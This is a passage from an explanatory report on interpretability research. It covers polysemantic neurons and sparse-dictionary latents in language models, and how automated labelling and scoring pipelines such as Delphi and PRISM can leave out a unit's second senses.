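# How often language-model neurons and sparse dictionary latents carry second meanings that their labels leave out

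## Neurons, dictionary latents and the labels attached to them

Interpretability researchers try to understand a neural network by breaking it into parts and finding out what each one responds to. A language model has too many parts for people to examine one at a time, so researchers usually have another language model do this. It reads some texts that activate a part and writes a short description. Public databases now list millions of parts, many with such a description.

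A label typically names one thing, but many neurons and dictionary latents respond to more than one. The hard part of measuring how often labels leave something out is deciding what counts as "more than one thing".

### What a neuron computes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to that vector. Part of each layer is an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on one token's vector at a time. In its older form the block multiplies the incoming vector $x$ by a matrix, sets the negative results to zero (the ReLU function), and multiplies by another matrix:

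$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a paper about a tool for inspecting neurons, treats each neuron separately, which makes the arithmetic easier to see. Neuron $i$ takes the dot product of $x$ with its input weights and applies a ReLU to get its activation, $a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_{\text{in},i}, x\rangle)$. It then adds the vector $a_i\,w_{\text{out},i}$ to the residual stream. A neuron activates, or fires, on a token when $a_i$ is above zero. Because $x$ carries information about the earlier text as well as the token itself, a neuron can fire on "bank" in one sentence and not in another.

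Many newer models use a gated version in which each neuron has two sets of input weights:

$$a_i = \mathrm{Swish}(\langle w_{\text{gate},i}, x\rangle)\cdot\langle w_{\text{in},i}, x\rangle$$

Swish is a smoothed ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so either factor can be positive or negative. This gives four combinations of signs, which can occur on different kinds of text. Gerstner and Schütze studied one neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B. In 67.7% of cases the gate was positive and the other factor negative, and the strongest of these activations tended to come just before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". In another 17% both factors were negative, and the strongest of these activations came where "again" was a likely next word, for instance after "once". The neuron's largest positive activations come from neither group, and Gerstner and Schütze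 found no obvious pattern in them. A reader who collects only those activations would therefore miss the neuron's clearest behavior even before writing a label.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small one-layer model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation for one neuron responding to such unrelated things is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features, or properties of the input, than it has dimensions. For example, two neurons span a plane, which can hold three feature directions at 120 degrees to one another. If only one feature is present, reading along its direction recovers its value, and reading along the other two gives negative numbers, which a ReLU sets to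 zero. Two neurons can therefore represent three features, as long as the features rarely occur together (if all three are equally strong, they cancel out). But three directions cannot all line up with two neurons, so at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small networks represented each feature with its own neuron when features were common. As features became rarer, the networks represented three features with two neurons, then six with four.

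A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it has two or more unrelated senses, even without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each align with their own neuron and both are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the features' directions are still perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues argue from the training objective. Suppose four equally likely, mutually exclusive features are each followed by a different next token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model predicts the right token for that feature and splits its probability evenly among three tokens for the others, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The polysemantic neuron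 gives better predictions, with no superposition involved. A method that undoes superposition may therefore leave some second senses in place.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions spread across many neurons, the obvious thing to try is to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that does this. It takes an activation vector $h$ from the model, expands it into a much longer vector $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds $h$ from the few entries that are left. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder, the decoder and the loss are

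$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e)$$

$$\hat h = W_d\,z + b_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

where the $b$ terms are learned offsets. The first part of the loss penalizes bad reconstruction. The second adds up the entries of $z$ and so pushes most of them to zero, with $\lambda$ setting how hard it pushes. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the model's activation space, and each coordinate of $z$, which determines how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction, is a latent. Many papers call it a feature. Shi and colleagues prefer "latent", on the grounds that whether these coordinates match the model's own features is the very thing researchers are trying to establish.

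Training with that loss favors accurate reconstruction and few active latents. The loss has no term for meaning, so a latent can fire on two unrelated kinds of text without penalty as long as both goals are met.

People often call a trained SAE a dictionary. They describe its size by its width, which is the number of latents, and its sparsity by its L0, which is the average number of latents active on one token. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses 26 SAEs of width 16k, one per layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, for a total of 425,984 latents, compared with the model's 239,616 MLP neurons. Dividing L0 by width gives the share of tokens on which the average latent fires, which is about 0.09% for a dictionary with a width of 131,072 and an L0 of 121. Newer designs control sparsity more directly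 than the penalty above. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest entries for each token, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes entries below it.

A transcoder has the same parts and a different target. It takes the vector $x$ that goes into an MLP block and predicts the vector that comes out:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\,x + b_e), \qquad \hat y = W_d\,z + b_d, \qquad \text{error} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat y\rVert_2^2$$

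with a sparsity constraint on $z$ as before. As *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains, an SAE gets to see the vector it has to reproduce, whereas a transcoder never does. It has to learn which inputs should switch a latent on and also what that latent should contribute to the output. An SAE latent is thus a piece of a representation, and a transcoder latent is closer to a piece of a computation. Transcoders also need a component with an input and an output, usually an MLP block, while SAEs can work directly on the residual stream, which *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) regards as the transcoder's only disadvantage. That paper favors a variant, the skip transcoder, with an extra linear path from input to output.

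Neurons are still useful for tracing a model's computations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many units are needed to account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons reproduced the behavior almost perfectly when everything else in the MLP layers was held at its average value, so neurons did about as well as SAE latents. Researchers who trace computations through neurons still have to read neuron labels.

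### What a public database shows for one unit

The largest public collection is Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by Johnny Lin. Users can search more than 50 million latents and other vectors, and Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists a further 8.6 million MLP neurons from ten models. Every unit has its own page. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a typical page shows the texts on which the unit fired most strongly, basic statistics, the output tokens that the unit makes more or less likely, and a box for trying out new text. The label is a short explanation that a language model wrote after seeing the top activations. Some labels are scored for how well they fit.

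Latent 20156 in a dictionary for layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B-IT is a fairly typical example. Neuronpedia labels it "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" by one method and "dashboard" by another. The tokens it promotes most are spellings of "dashboard". It fires on 0.003% of tokens, about a thirtieth of the average for its dictionary (the one with an L0 of 121). If that figure comes from the sample of roughly three million tokens listed on the page, the latent fired about a hundred times. A second sense that made up a tenth of its activity would have appeared about ten times, which would be easy to miss.

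Other pages have less information. The Neuronpedia page for a latent from the small model Pythia-70M has one label, "technical terms related to electrical or mechanical components", and no score. Neuronpedia warns that automatic labelling often fails to describe a latent accurately. Wrong or partial labels also make units harder to find, because one of the two ways to search the collection is by label text. Someone who searches that way for a sense that a unit's label omits won't find the unit.

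### What counts as a second sense

In this report, a sense is one kind of input that activates a unit and that a reader would describe as a single thing. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) similarly defines a polysemantic unit as one associated with several unrelated concepts. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding whether concepts are unrelated. A workable test is whether one short phrase fits all the texts that activate the unit without also fitting many texts that don't.

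As an invented example, a latent might fire on code for acquiring and releasing locks, and also on the phrase "on the other hand". The only description that covers both is a list joined by "or". This is a clear case of a missing second meaning, because the two senses are unrelated and the label "lock handling in code" omits one of them.

A unit that fires on years, on "March 3" and on "03/03/2021" has one sense with several forms, because a reader would call all of these dates. The label "dates" would be too broad for a unit that fired on years and weekdays but never on months. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which presents a method for giving one unit several descriptions, defines a concept as a cluster of inputs that produce similar activations. Under that definition, three date formats could count as three concepts. The same paper examines a neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI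 had tagged "possibly monosemantic" (having a single sense) and finds that it responds to quantities and time periods, to personal experiences or opinions, and to indefinite articles before nouns. These descriptions look unrelated, but indefinite articles occur in almost any English text, so the last one may not identify a distinct sense.

A unit that fires on "bank" in both meanings is harder to classify. The phrase "the word 'bank'" covers every case, so the unit passes the test for a single sense, but a count based on dictionary meanings would give it two. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that such a unit may be tracking the form of the word and that researchers shouldn't take it as evidence of two compressed concepts. Units tied to particular words are not rare. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish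 Trained and Random Transformers*, observe that a significant proportion of SAE latents fire on only one token or a handful. However the senses are counted, the label "financial institutions" leaves out the rivers, while "the word 'bank'" leaves nothing out. A multi-sense rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers treated words like this one.

Some units have a clear pattern at high activation but not at lower activation. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes one in the small model SmolLM2-135M. In the top seven tenths of its activation range, it seems to fire inside docstrings, the explanatory notes in Python code. Below that, it fires in a wider range of contexts that aren't code. This mixture doesn't count as a second meaning, because a reader can't describe it as one thing. It may still contain a second meaning that nobody has identified yet,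 and a person who reads only the strongest examples would miss it. The automatic label for this unit begins "Special characters and symbols used for various purposes", which is too vague to settle what it covers.

Readers also have to use judgement when they guess what a neuron's top texts have in common. Users commenting on Neuronpedia puzzled over a neuron whose top texts looked like sports, but which also activated more weakly on texts such as a sentence about ozone levels in Los Angeles. One suggestion was that the neuron responds to words near numbers, which are common in sports writing. A later comment returned to the sports explanation and called the other texts "a real head-scratcher". If the suggestion about numbers is right, the neuron has one sense and "sports" is too narrow a label. If it's a sports neuron, the ozone sentence is either noise or a marginal example of a second sense.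 Two careful people could therefore count different numbers of senses without either making a mistake.

### Two rates and their product

The multi-sense rate is the share of units that have more than one sense. It is a fact about the model or the dictionary, and it would be the same if nobody had ever written a label. The omission rate is the share of those multi-sense units whose stored label leaves out at least one sense, so it depends on the labelling as well. Multiplying them gives the prevalence of undocumented second senses among all units:

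$$\frac{\text{multi-sense units}}{\text{all units}} \times \frac{\text{multi-sense units with an incomplete label}}{\text{multi-sense units}} = \frac{\text{multi-sense units with an incomplete label}}{\text{all units}}$$

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents, 400 of them have several senses, and 300 of those 400 have incomplete labels. The multi-sense rate is then 40%, the omission rate is 75%, and 30% of all latents have a second sense that their labels leave out.

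If 30% of units have undocumented second senses, the multi-sense rate could be 60% and the omission rate 50%, or they could be 30% and 100%. The remedies would differ, because a cleaner dictionary lowers the multi-sense rate, whereas better labelling can only lower the omission rate. A study that measures only the multi-sense rate gives an upper limit on the prevalence of undocumented second senses. If it finds a rate of 40%, the prevalence could be anywhere from zero to 40%.

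Multiplying the two rates is also valid only if both describe the same units and define a sense in the same way. If the multi-sense rate comes from randomly drawn latents and the omission rate comes from latents picked because their labels looked wrong, the product describes neither group. A latent with a single sense adds nothing to the product, even if its label is wrong.

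## How an automated label comes to record only one sense

Most automated labels come from versions of one procedure. Researchers run a model over a large body of text and record where each unit fires. For each unit, they pick some of the texts that activated it, ask a second language model (the explainer) what those texts have in common, and store its answer as the label. They may then give the label to a judge model, ask it to predict which texts activate the unit, and score the label by how often the judge is right. A second sense can be lost at any step before the scoring, and its loss may hardly change the score.

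Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using GPT-4 to label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. GPT-4 received sequences of tokens with the neuron's activation on each one and wrote a short explanation (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). OpenAI released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, adapted the procedure to SAE latents in 2024 and made the scoring far cheaper. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the later version, a software library called Delphi, with which labelling a million latents costs about $200.

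The invented latent that fires on lock-handling code (sense A) and on the phrase "on the other hand" (sense B) can show where the losses occur. Suppose 80% of the texts that activate it contain sense A, and the other 20% contain sense B and activate it half as strongly.

### Collecting texts and choosing examples

A label can't include a sense that never appears in the corpus. If someone collected activations only from a code repository, the lock latent would appear to have one sense, and no later step could correct this.

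The problem predates automated labelling. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. These sentences could suggest one clear meaning for a neuron in one dataset and a different meaning in another. The researchers attributed this partly to common datasets covering only narrow slices of possible English.

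The choice of corpus still matters for dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues collected activations over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public training corpus, for dictionaries with 131k latents trained on Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of the latents in a layer never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. When they switched to the Pile, a corpus closer to the dictionaries' own training data, those figures fell to 1% and 15%. If a corpus can fail to activate some latents at all, it can presumably also miss one sense of a latent that does fire. Public pages about latents often rely on smaller samples. The Neuronpedia page for one latent in Gemma-2-2B lists 16,384 passages of 128 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens.

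Choosing examples causes the next loss. The simplest method is to show the explainer the texts with the strongest activations. For the lock latent, the top 20 are all lock code, because the phrase "on the other hand" never activates it strongly enough to rank among them. The explainer gets no examples of sense B, so even a perfect explainer would leave it out.

Paulo and colleagues give a real example. When the explainer was given only the top texts for one latent, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it was given texts from the whole range of activations, it also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", from the television show. The second label was much better at predicting where the latent fires. The latent may not have two senses, since "words beginning with 'buff'" would cover most of what it responds to, but either way the first label leaves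 out the references to Buffy.

Drawing examples at random from all the activating texts makes the label less likely to omit a sense. If a sense makes up a share $s$ of the activating texts, the chance that $n$ random examples contain none of it is $(1-s)^n$. With 20 examples, a sense with a 20% share is absent 1.2% of the time, and a sense with a 5% share is absent 36% of the time.

| Share of activating texts | None among 20 examples | None among 40 | At most one among 40 |
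|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 36% | 13% | 40% |
| 1% | 82% | 67% | 94% |

Delphi shows the explainer 40 examples, each 32 tokens long. If 39 of them are lock code and one contains "on the other hand", the explainer could reasonably treat the odd one out as noise, because a single example isn't much of a pattern.

Random examples can also produce a worse label, however. Paulo and colleagues describe another latent whose top texts are about food, often leftovers. The label based on those texts was 89% accurate at distinguishing texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. The label based on random examples vaguely described words near prepositions and articles, and was 54% accurate, barely better than guessing, because the weaker activations had obscured the pattern. Across more than 500 latents, median accuracy was 72% for labels based on top texts and 74%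 for labels based on random ones, so the choice makes little difference on average but a large difference for some latents.

### Asking for one short description

Suppose the explainer's examples do include both senses of the lock latent. Of 20 random examples, about 16 would be lock code and four would contain "on the other hand". The explainer could still describe only the majority, or give a description vague enough to cover everything, such as "technical terms and connecting phrases", when an accurate label would list both senses.

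Delphi's prompt discourages labels that list more than one sense. It includes an instruction to find the features common to the examples, along with "Do not make lists of possible interpretations" and "Keep your interpretations short and concise." The explainer also doesn't have to mention examples that seem uninformative. These instructions are reasonable for a latent with one sense, where a list would usually be hedging. For a latent with two senses, they make an incomplete or vague label more likely, though the same pipeline also produced the label that mentioned both buffers and Buffy. Some newer methods prompt for several descriptions from the start.

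A better explainer may not help much while the format stays the same. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person, and the median detection scores were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.74 respectively. Current models may well notice patterns that these two models from 2024 missed, but they still can't describe a sense that is absent from their examples, and a prompt that rules out lists constrains them too.

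Short labels also leave out details that the labeller knew. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalyzed 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand for an earlier project. The labels averaged three words. The experts had added notes to 70 of the latents, and 39 of those notes contained words such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except", which suggests that the label alone didn't fully describe the latent. The experts labelled 101 latents "plural nouns", and the notes on some of these mentioned algebra or scientific contexts. A database that keeps only the labels loses these details. A hedged note isn't enough to show that a latent has a second sense, since "mostly plural nouns" may just describe a noisy latent with one sense.

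Labelling a unit with several methods doesn't necessarily capture more of its senses. One latent on Neuronpedia has three labels: "structured data representations and hierarchical relationships", "Tree structures and hierarchical relationships" and "tree levels and nodes". All three are versions of the same idea. If the methods use similar texts and each is limited to one pattern, their labels will tend to repeat the same sense.

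OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 summary of the GPT-2 work that neurons may be highly polysemantic, in which case a short explanation may be impossible.

### How the scores work

Scoring is supposed to catch bad labels. Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation, in which a judge model reads the label and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. Researchers usually compute it on a mix of random texts and the texts that activate the neuron most strongly. Over 1,000 of the GPT-2 neurons, a small minority, scored at least 0.8, which according to OpenAI means that the label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior. Even for these neurons, the score wasn't meant to show that the label explains weaker activations.

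Delphi mainly uses two scores that take less compute. For detection, the judge reads the label and a few whole texts, and predicts whether the unit fires anywhere in each text. For fuzzing, some tokens in the texts are marked, and the judge predicts whether they are the ones that activate the unit. The two scores can differ, as with a latent that Paulo and colleagues describe, labelled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognize a marked "is" as a linking verb, but almost any text contains a linking verb, so the label didn't help the judge predict which texts activate the latent.

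Both scores are accuracies. If the test has equal numbers of activating and silent texts, the detection score is

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(r + q)$$

where $r$ is the share of activating texts that the judge gets right and $q$ is the share of silent texts that it gets right.

Suppose the lock latent's label, "lock handling in code", is tested on 50 activating and 50 silent texts. If the activating texts are representative of everything the latent fires on, 40 of them are lock code and 10 contain "on the other hand". The judge gets the 40 right and the 10 wrong. It also gets all 50 silent texts right, because none of them has anything to do with locks, so the accuracy is 0.90. If the activating texts come only from the top of the activation range, all 50 are lock code and the accuracy is 1.00, even though the label still leaves out "on the other hand".

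A score of 0.90 is also high compared with the scores of real labels. For one of Paulo and colleagues' Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, the median detection score was 0.74, and three quarters of the labels scored 0.85 or less. A label that omits a fifth of what its latent responds to, but is otherwise perfect, would score in the top quarter, so someone who filtered the database by score to remove bad labels would keep it.

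### What a high score rules out

When the test texts come from the whole range of activations, the score does limit how much the label can be missing. Since $q$ can't exceed 1, the formula gives

$$1 - r \le 2(1 - \text{accuracy})$$

A label with a detection score of 0.90 can therefore fail on at most 20% of the activating texts in the test, and one with a score of 0.95 on at most 10%. So a very high score is good evidence that the label doesn't omit a large sense, but little evidence about small ones. Omitting a sense with a 5% share lowers an otherwise perfect label's score by only 0.025, which is less than the expected error in a test with a hundred texts. This may partly explain why showing the explainer more examples barely raises the scores. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median detection score was 0.72 with 20 examples, 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60. More examples should uncover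 more of the rare senses, but adding those senses to the label would hardly change its score.

The limit can also be used to estimate a missing sense's share of the activating texts from the label's detection score. The label that described only buffers scored 0.74. If all its errors came from the missing "buff" words, those words would make up about 52% of the activating texts. But a low score can also come from a vague label, mistakes by the judge, or a unit that is easier to describe by its effect on the model's output than by its input. Paulo and colleagues found one latent of that last kind, which makes the model produce words related to reputation and has a detection score of 0.6.

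Breaking the score down by activation strength gives more information. The Delphi study tested labels on 10 texts from each tenth of the activation range. The lock latent's label would be right about the top eight tenths and wrong about the bottom two, which could be a sign of a second sense. But this pattern is common. EleutherAI found that weak activations tend to be less related to what a latent seems to represent, so labels do worse on them even when there may be no second sense. Someone would have to read the weakly activating texts to tell whether the label missed one.

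All of this assumes that the test contains enough texts that activate the latent. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. If the test texts are a random sample of the corpus, probably none of them mentions either. A judge given the label "Socrates" would then predict that the latent will not fire on any text and get a perfect score, as would a judge given almost any other label.

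Their alternative is to show the judge three texts at a time, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the unit's activation range, and ask it to rank them. A rare unit can no longer pass by default, but the test may still miss a weak second sense. If the texts with "on the other hand" all fall into the lowest group, a judge whose label mentions only locks will correctly rank them last. The test would work better on a latent whose senses are about equally strong, because the judge would then often rank a text from the missing sense too low.

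### Labels that are too broad

The best-known criticism of these scores concerns labels that are too broad, whereas a label that omits a sense is too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers nearly all the activating texts, but low precision because it also covers many texts that don't activate the latent. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has high precision but low recall, because it leaves out the texts with "won't".

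Scores that use random silent texts detect low recall well but low precision poorly, which researchers call recall bias. If 1% of the silent test texts contain "stop", the broad label still gets an accuracy of 0.995. The narrow label loses half a percentage point of accuracy for every percentage point of activating texts it misses. Overly broad explanations have been a problem since the method began, and Bills and colleagues credit their co-author Leo Gao with first noticing them.

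Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, propose testing labels on texts that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the latent. For the "stop" latent, these might include "the bus stop" or "please stop". A judge given the broad label would wrongly expect the latent to fire on them, lowering the label's score. Ma and colleagues report that such tests expose biases in existing labelling methods.

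The correction makes scores more informative, but it doesn't help with omissions and could make them harder to notice. The lock latent could be labelled "lock handling in code", which omits sense B, or given the vague label "technical terms and connecting phrases". If the vague label fits all the activating texts, a tenth of random silent texts and half of the similar ones, it scores 0.95 with random silent texts and 0.75 with similar ones. The incomplete label scores 0.90 with random silent texts and stays at 0.90 with similar ones, as long as it describes lock code precisely. The correction rightly ranks the vague label lower, but the higher-ranked label still has a sense missing, and only a label that named both senses precisely would score higher. Ma and colleagues do treat polysemanticity as a separate failing of current labels. They also propose a structured label with several components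 and an explainer that revises its label step by step, and report that both improve the explanations.

### Whether the unit fires on everything its label covers

A label can also be broader than what the unit responds to. A latent whose top-activating texts are all about watermelons may fail to activate on many other texts about watermelons. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure this without using labels. They show a language model 15 texts that activate a latent and ask it to write 10 similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

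They applied the method to a dictionary with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. After they excluded latents that were too rare or that depended on longer contexts, 2,061 of a sample of 10,000 remained. Of these, 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, but 82 of those (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The quality of the new texts doesn't explain these low sensitivities. Human raters who didn't know where each text came from judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries.

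A latent can have high sensitivity even if its label is incomplete. Sensitivity is the chance that the latent fires on a text of the kind its label describes. An omission means that the latent also fires on texts of another kind. The lock latent could therefore have a sensitivity of 1.00 without anyone noticing sense B. Tian and colleagues take 10 of their 15 examples from the strongest activations, which for this latent are all lock code. They sample the other five, favoring stronger activations. If the weight is proportional to strength, each of the five has a one-in-nine chance of being a text with "on the other hand", and there is a 55% chance that none of them is. In that case, the language model would write 10 new pieces of lock code, and the latent would fire on all of them.

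EleutherAI's generation score has the same limitation. A language model writes texts from the label, and researchers count how many activate the unit. Given the label "lock handling in code", the model writes about locks. EleutherAI points out that such a test could miss whole parts of what a latent responds to.

### High scores without a trained model

Heap and colleagues tested whether labelling scores depend on the model having learned anything. They replaced the trained weights of the Pythia models, open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of similar size. They then trained SAEs on both the original and the randomized models, and labelled and scored 100 latents from each SAE. In many settings, the fuzzing scores were similar for the original and randomized models, and the gap narrowed as the models got larger. As a control, they gave each token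 a new random vector every time it appeared, so that nothing in the model could depend consistently on the text. Scores then fell nearly to chance.

Even so, the scores evidently reflect whether a latent follows a pattern that a label can describe. Paulo and colleagues tested a dictionary with random directions on a trained model, and its median detection score was 0.54, compared with 0.74 for a trained dictionary and 0.51 for labels assigned at random. Heap and colleagues argue that a randomized model also has such patterns, because its activations still depend on which token it is reading. The latents from their randomized models tended to fire on just one or a few tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

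A high average detection score can hide missing senses, because latents tied to one token are easy to label completely and raise the average for the whole dictionary. Suppose 70% of the latents in a dictionary have one sense and perfect labels, while the other 30% resemble the lock latent, each with a label that leaves out a fifth of the activating texts. The average detection score would be 0.97, even though every latent with a second sense had an incomplete label.

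## Sorting a unit's activating texts into senses

A label can score well and still leave out a sense, so counting a unit's senses requires going back to the texts that activate it. Reading thousands of texts by hand is slow, and two recent methods speed it up with clustering algorithms, which group similar items. PRISM groups the texts that activate a unit and labels each group, while NeuronScope has a language model describe the texts and then groups the descriptions. Both find possible senses that a single label would probably miss. Using them to estimate the share of units with more than one sense is much harder, because a group of similar texts isn't necessarily a sense.

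### How PRISM produces five labels

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues start with C4, a large corpus of web pages. They cut or pad each text to 512 tokens and average the unit's activation over the whole text. They then take 1,000 texts evenly spaced between the 99th percentile of this average and its maximum, which gives a wider range than taking only the strongest few.

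Next, an embedding model turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. The k-means algorithm sorts these vectors into $k$ groups. It starts with $k$ centers, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The user chooses $k$, and Kopf and colleagues use five. Finally, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 most strongly activating texts in each group, with the most active tokens in square brackets, and writes a short label for what they have in common.

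Every unit therefore gets five labels, however many senses it has. To measure how much the labels differ, PRISM embeds them as well and averages the cosine similarity over all ten pairs:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{1\le i<j\le 5}\cos\big(e(s_i),\,e(s_j)\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is a label, $e(s_i)$ is its vector, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Kopf and colleagues call the result the polysemanticity score, a confusing name because a lower score means the unit is more polysemantic.

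Units with the same number of senses can have different scores. Suppose that two labels have a similarity of 0.8 if they describe the same sense and 0.3 if they describe different senses. A unit with two senses scores 0.60 if four of its five groups belong to one sense, and 0.50 if the groups split three and two. A unit with one broad sense could also score 0.60 if its five labels all differed moderately.

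A bigger problem is that the embedding model gets the whole text, without the activating tokens marked, so the groups tend to follow the text's subject. For the invented latent that fires on lock-handling code and on "on the other hand", k-means might put Python code in one group and database code in another, although both are about locks. Texts containing "on the other hand" could be scattered across several groups, because the phrase turns up in writing about politics, cooking and football. The brackets help Gemini only at the labelling stage, after the groups are fixed.

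Something like this may have happened with latent 4369 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. One of its labels is "A person's name containing 'ib'", and another is "International Business Machines (a technology company) and cystic fibrosis". The latent may simply respond to the letters "ib", which also appear in "IBM" and "fibrosis", even though the second label seems to describe two unrelated senses. If so, a reader would count one sense, while an embedding model would find little in common between a computer company, a disease and a person's name.

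### Comparing neurons and latents

Kopf and colleagues applied PRISM to MLP neurons from GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and to SAE latents from GPT-2 Small and Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. They randomly chose 20 units from each of an early, a middle and a late layer, for a total of 60 per model, but GPT-2 Small had only 59 with labels to compare against.

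The Gemma Scope latents had the most similar labels at every depth. The Llama neurons had the least similar labels, often close to a random baseline that Kopf and colleagues made by giving each unit five labels written for other units. Similarity didn't rise or fall consistently with depth. The difference between these two groups could mean that Gemma Scope latents have close to one sense each and Llama neurons have many, but the units come from four different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of using a dictionary from other differences between the models.

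To test a label, the researchers ask Gemini to write 10 texts that fit it, then compare the unit's activations on these with those on 1,000 control texts from Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks, blog posts and stories. They score the label by its AUC, the probability that a random text written for the label activates the unit more strongly than a random control text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

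The published version of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports an average AUC of only 0.52 for the labels of Llama neurons. Labels that describe nothing in particular will also differ from one another, so the low similarity of Llama's labels could mean that its neurons have many senses or that the labels are mostly wrong. The labels for Gemma Scope latents did even worse, with an average AUC of 0.43. Five similar labels are weak evidence for a single sense if none of them predicts when the latent fires.

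The labels for GPT-2 XL neurons were better. For neuron 3815 in layer 47, which OpenAI had tagged "possibly monosemantic", the AUCs were 0.99 for quantities and time periods, 0.98 for personal experiences or opinions, and 0.99 for indefinite articles. These scores are good evidence that all three kinds of text activate the neuron more than the control texts do, but weaker evidence that the neuron has three senses, because a single sentence can fit all three labels. "I waited an hour for a table" is a personal experience with a time period and two indefinite articles. If the neuron responded only to phrases like "an hour", texts written for any of the labels would probably contain some. A better test would use texts that fit only one label, such as a first-person opinion with no quantities or indefinite articles.

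Kopf and colleagues also checked the similarity score against human judgement. Seven students from two institutions, none of them involved in the project, each reviewed eight units. For each unit, they read the five groups of 20 texts, labelled each group, and rated how similar their labels were on an 11-point scale from 0 to 1. Their ratings broadly agreed with PRISM's scores. One GPT-2 XL neuron got 0.40 from the raters and 0.38 from PRISM. Two Gemma Scope latents, one of which responds to expressions of time, got 0.90 and 0.80 from the raters and also scored high with PRISM.

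Eight units is a small sample, but the agreement suggests that the cosine formula reasonably approximates how similar a person would find five labels. It doesn't validate the groups, because the raters received texts that k-means had already sorted, and nobody asked them whether one short phrase would fit all 100 texts. If k-means had split one sense by subject, the raters would have written labels about different subjects and rated them as dissimilar, just as PRISM did.

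### Whether five labels describe a neuron better than one

Kopf and colleagues argue that several labels describe a unit more accurately than one. Their main evidence is the AUC of the best of the five labels, which averages 0.85 on GPT-2 XL neurons, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single labels on the same neurons.

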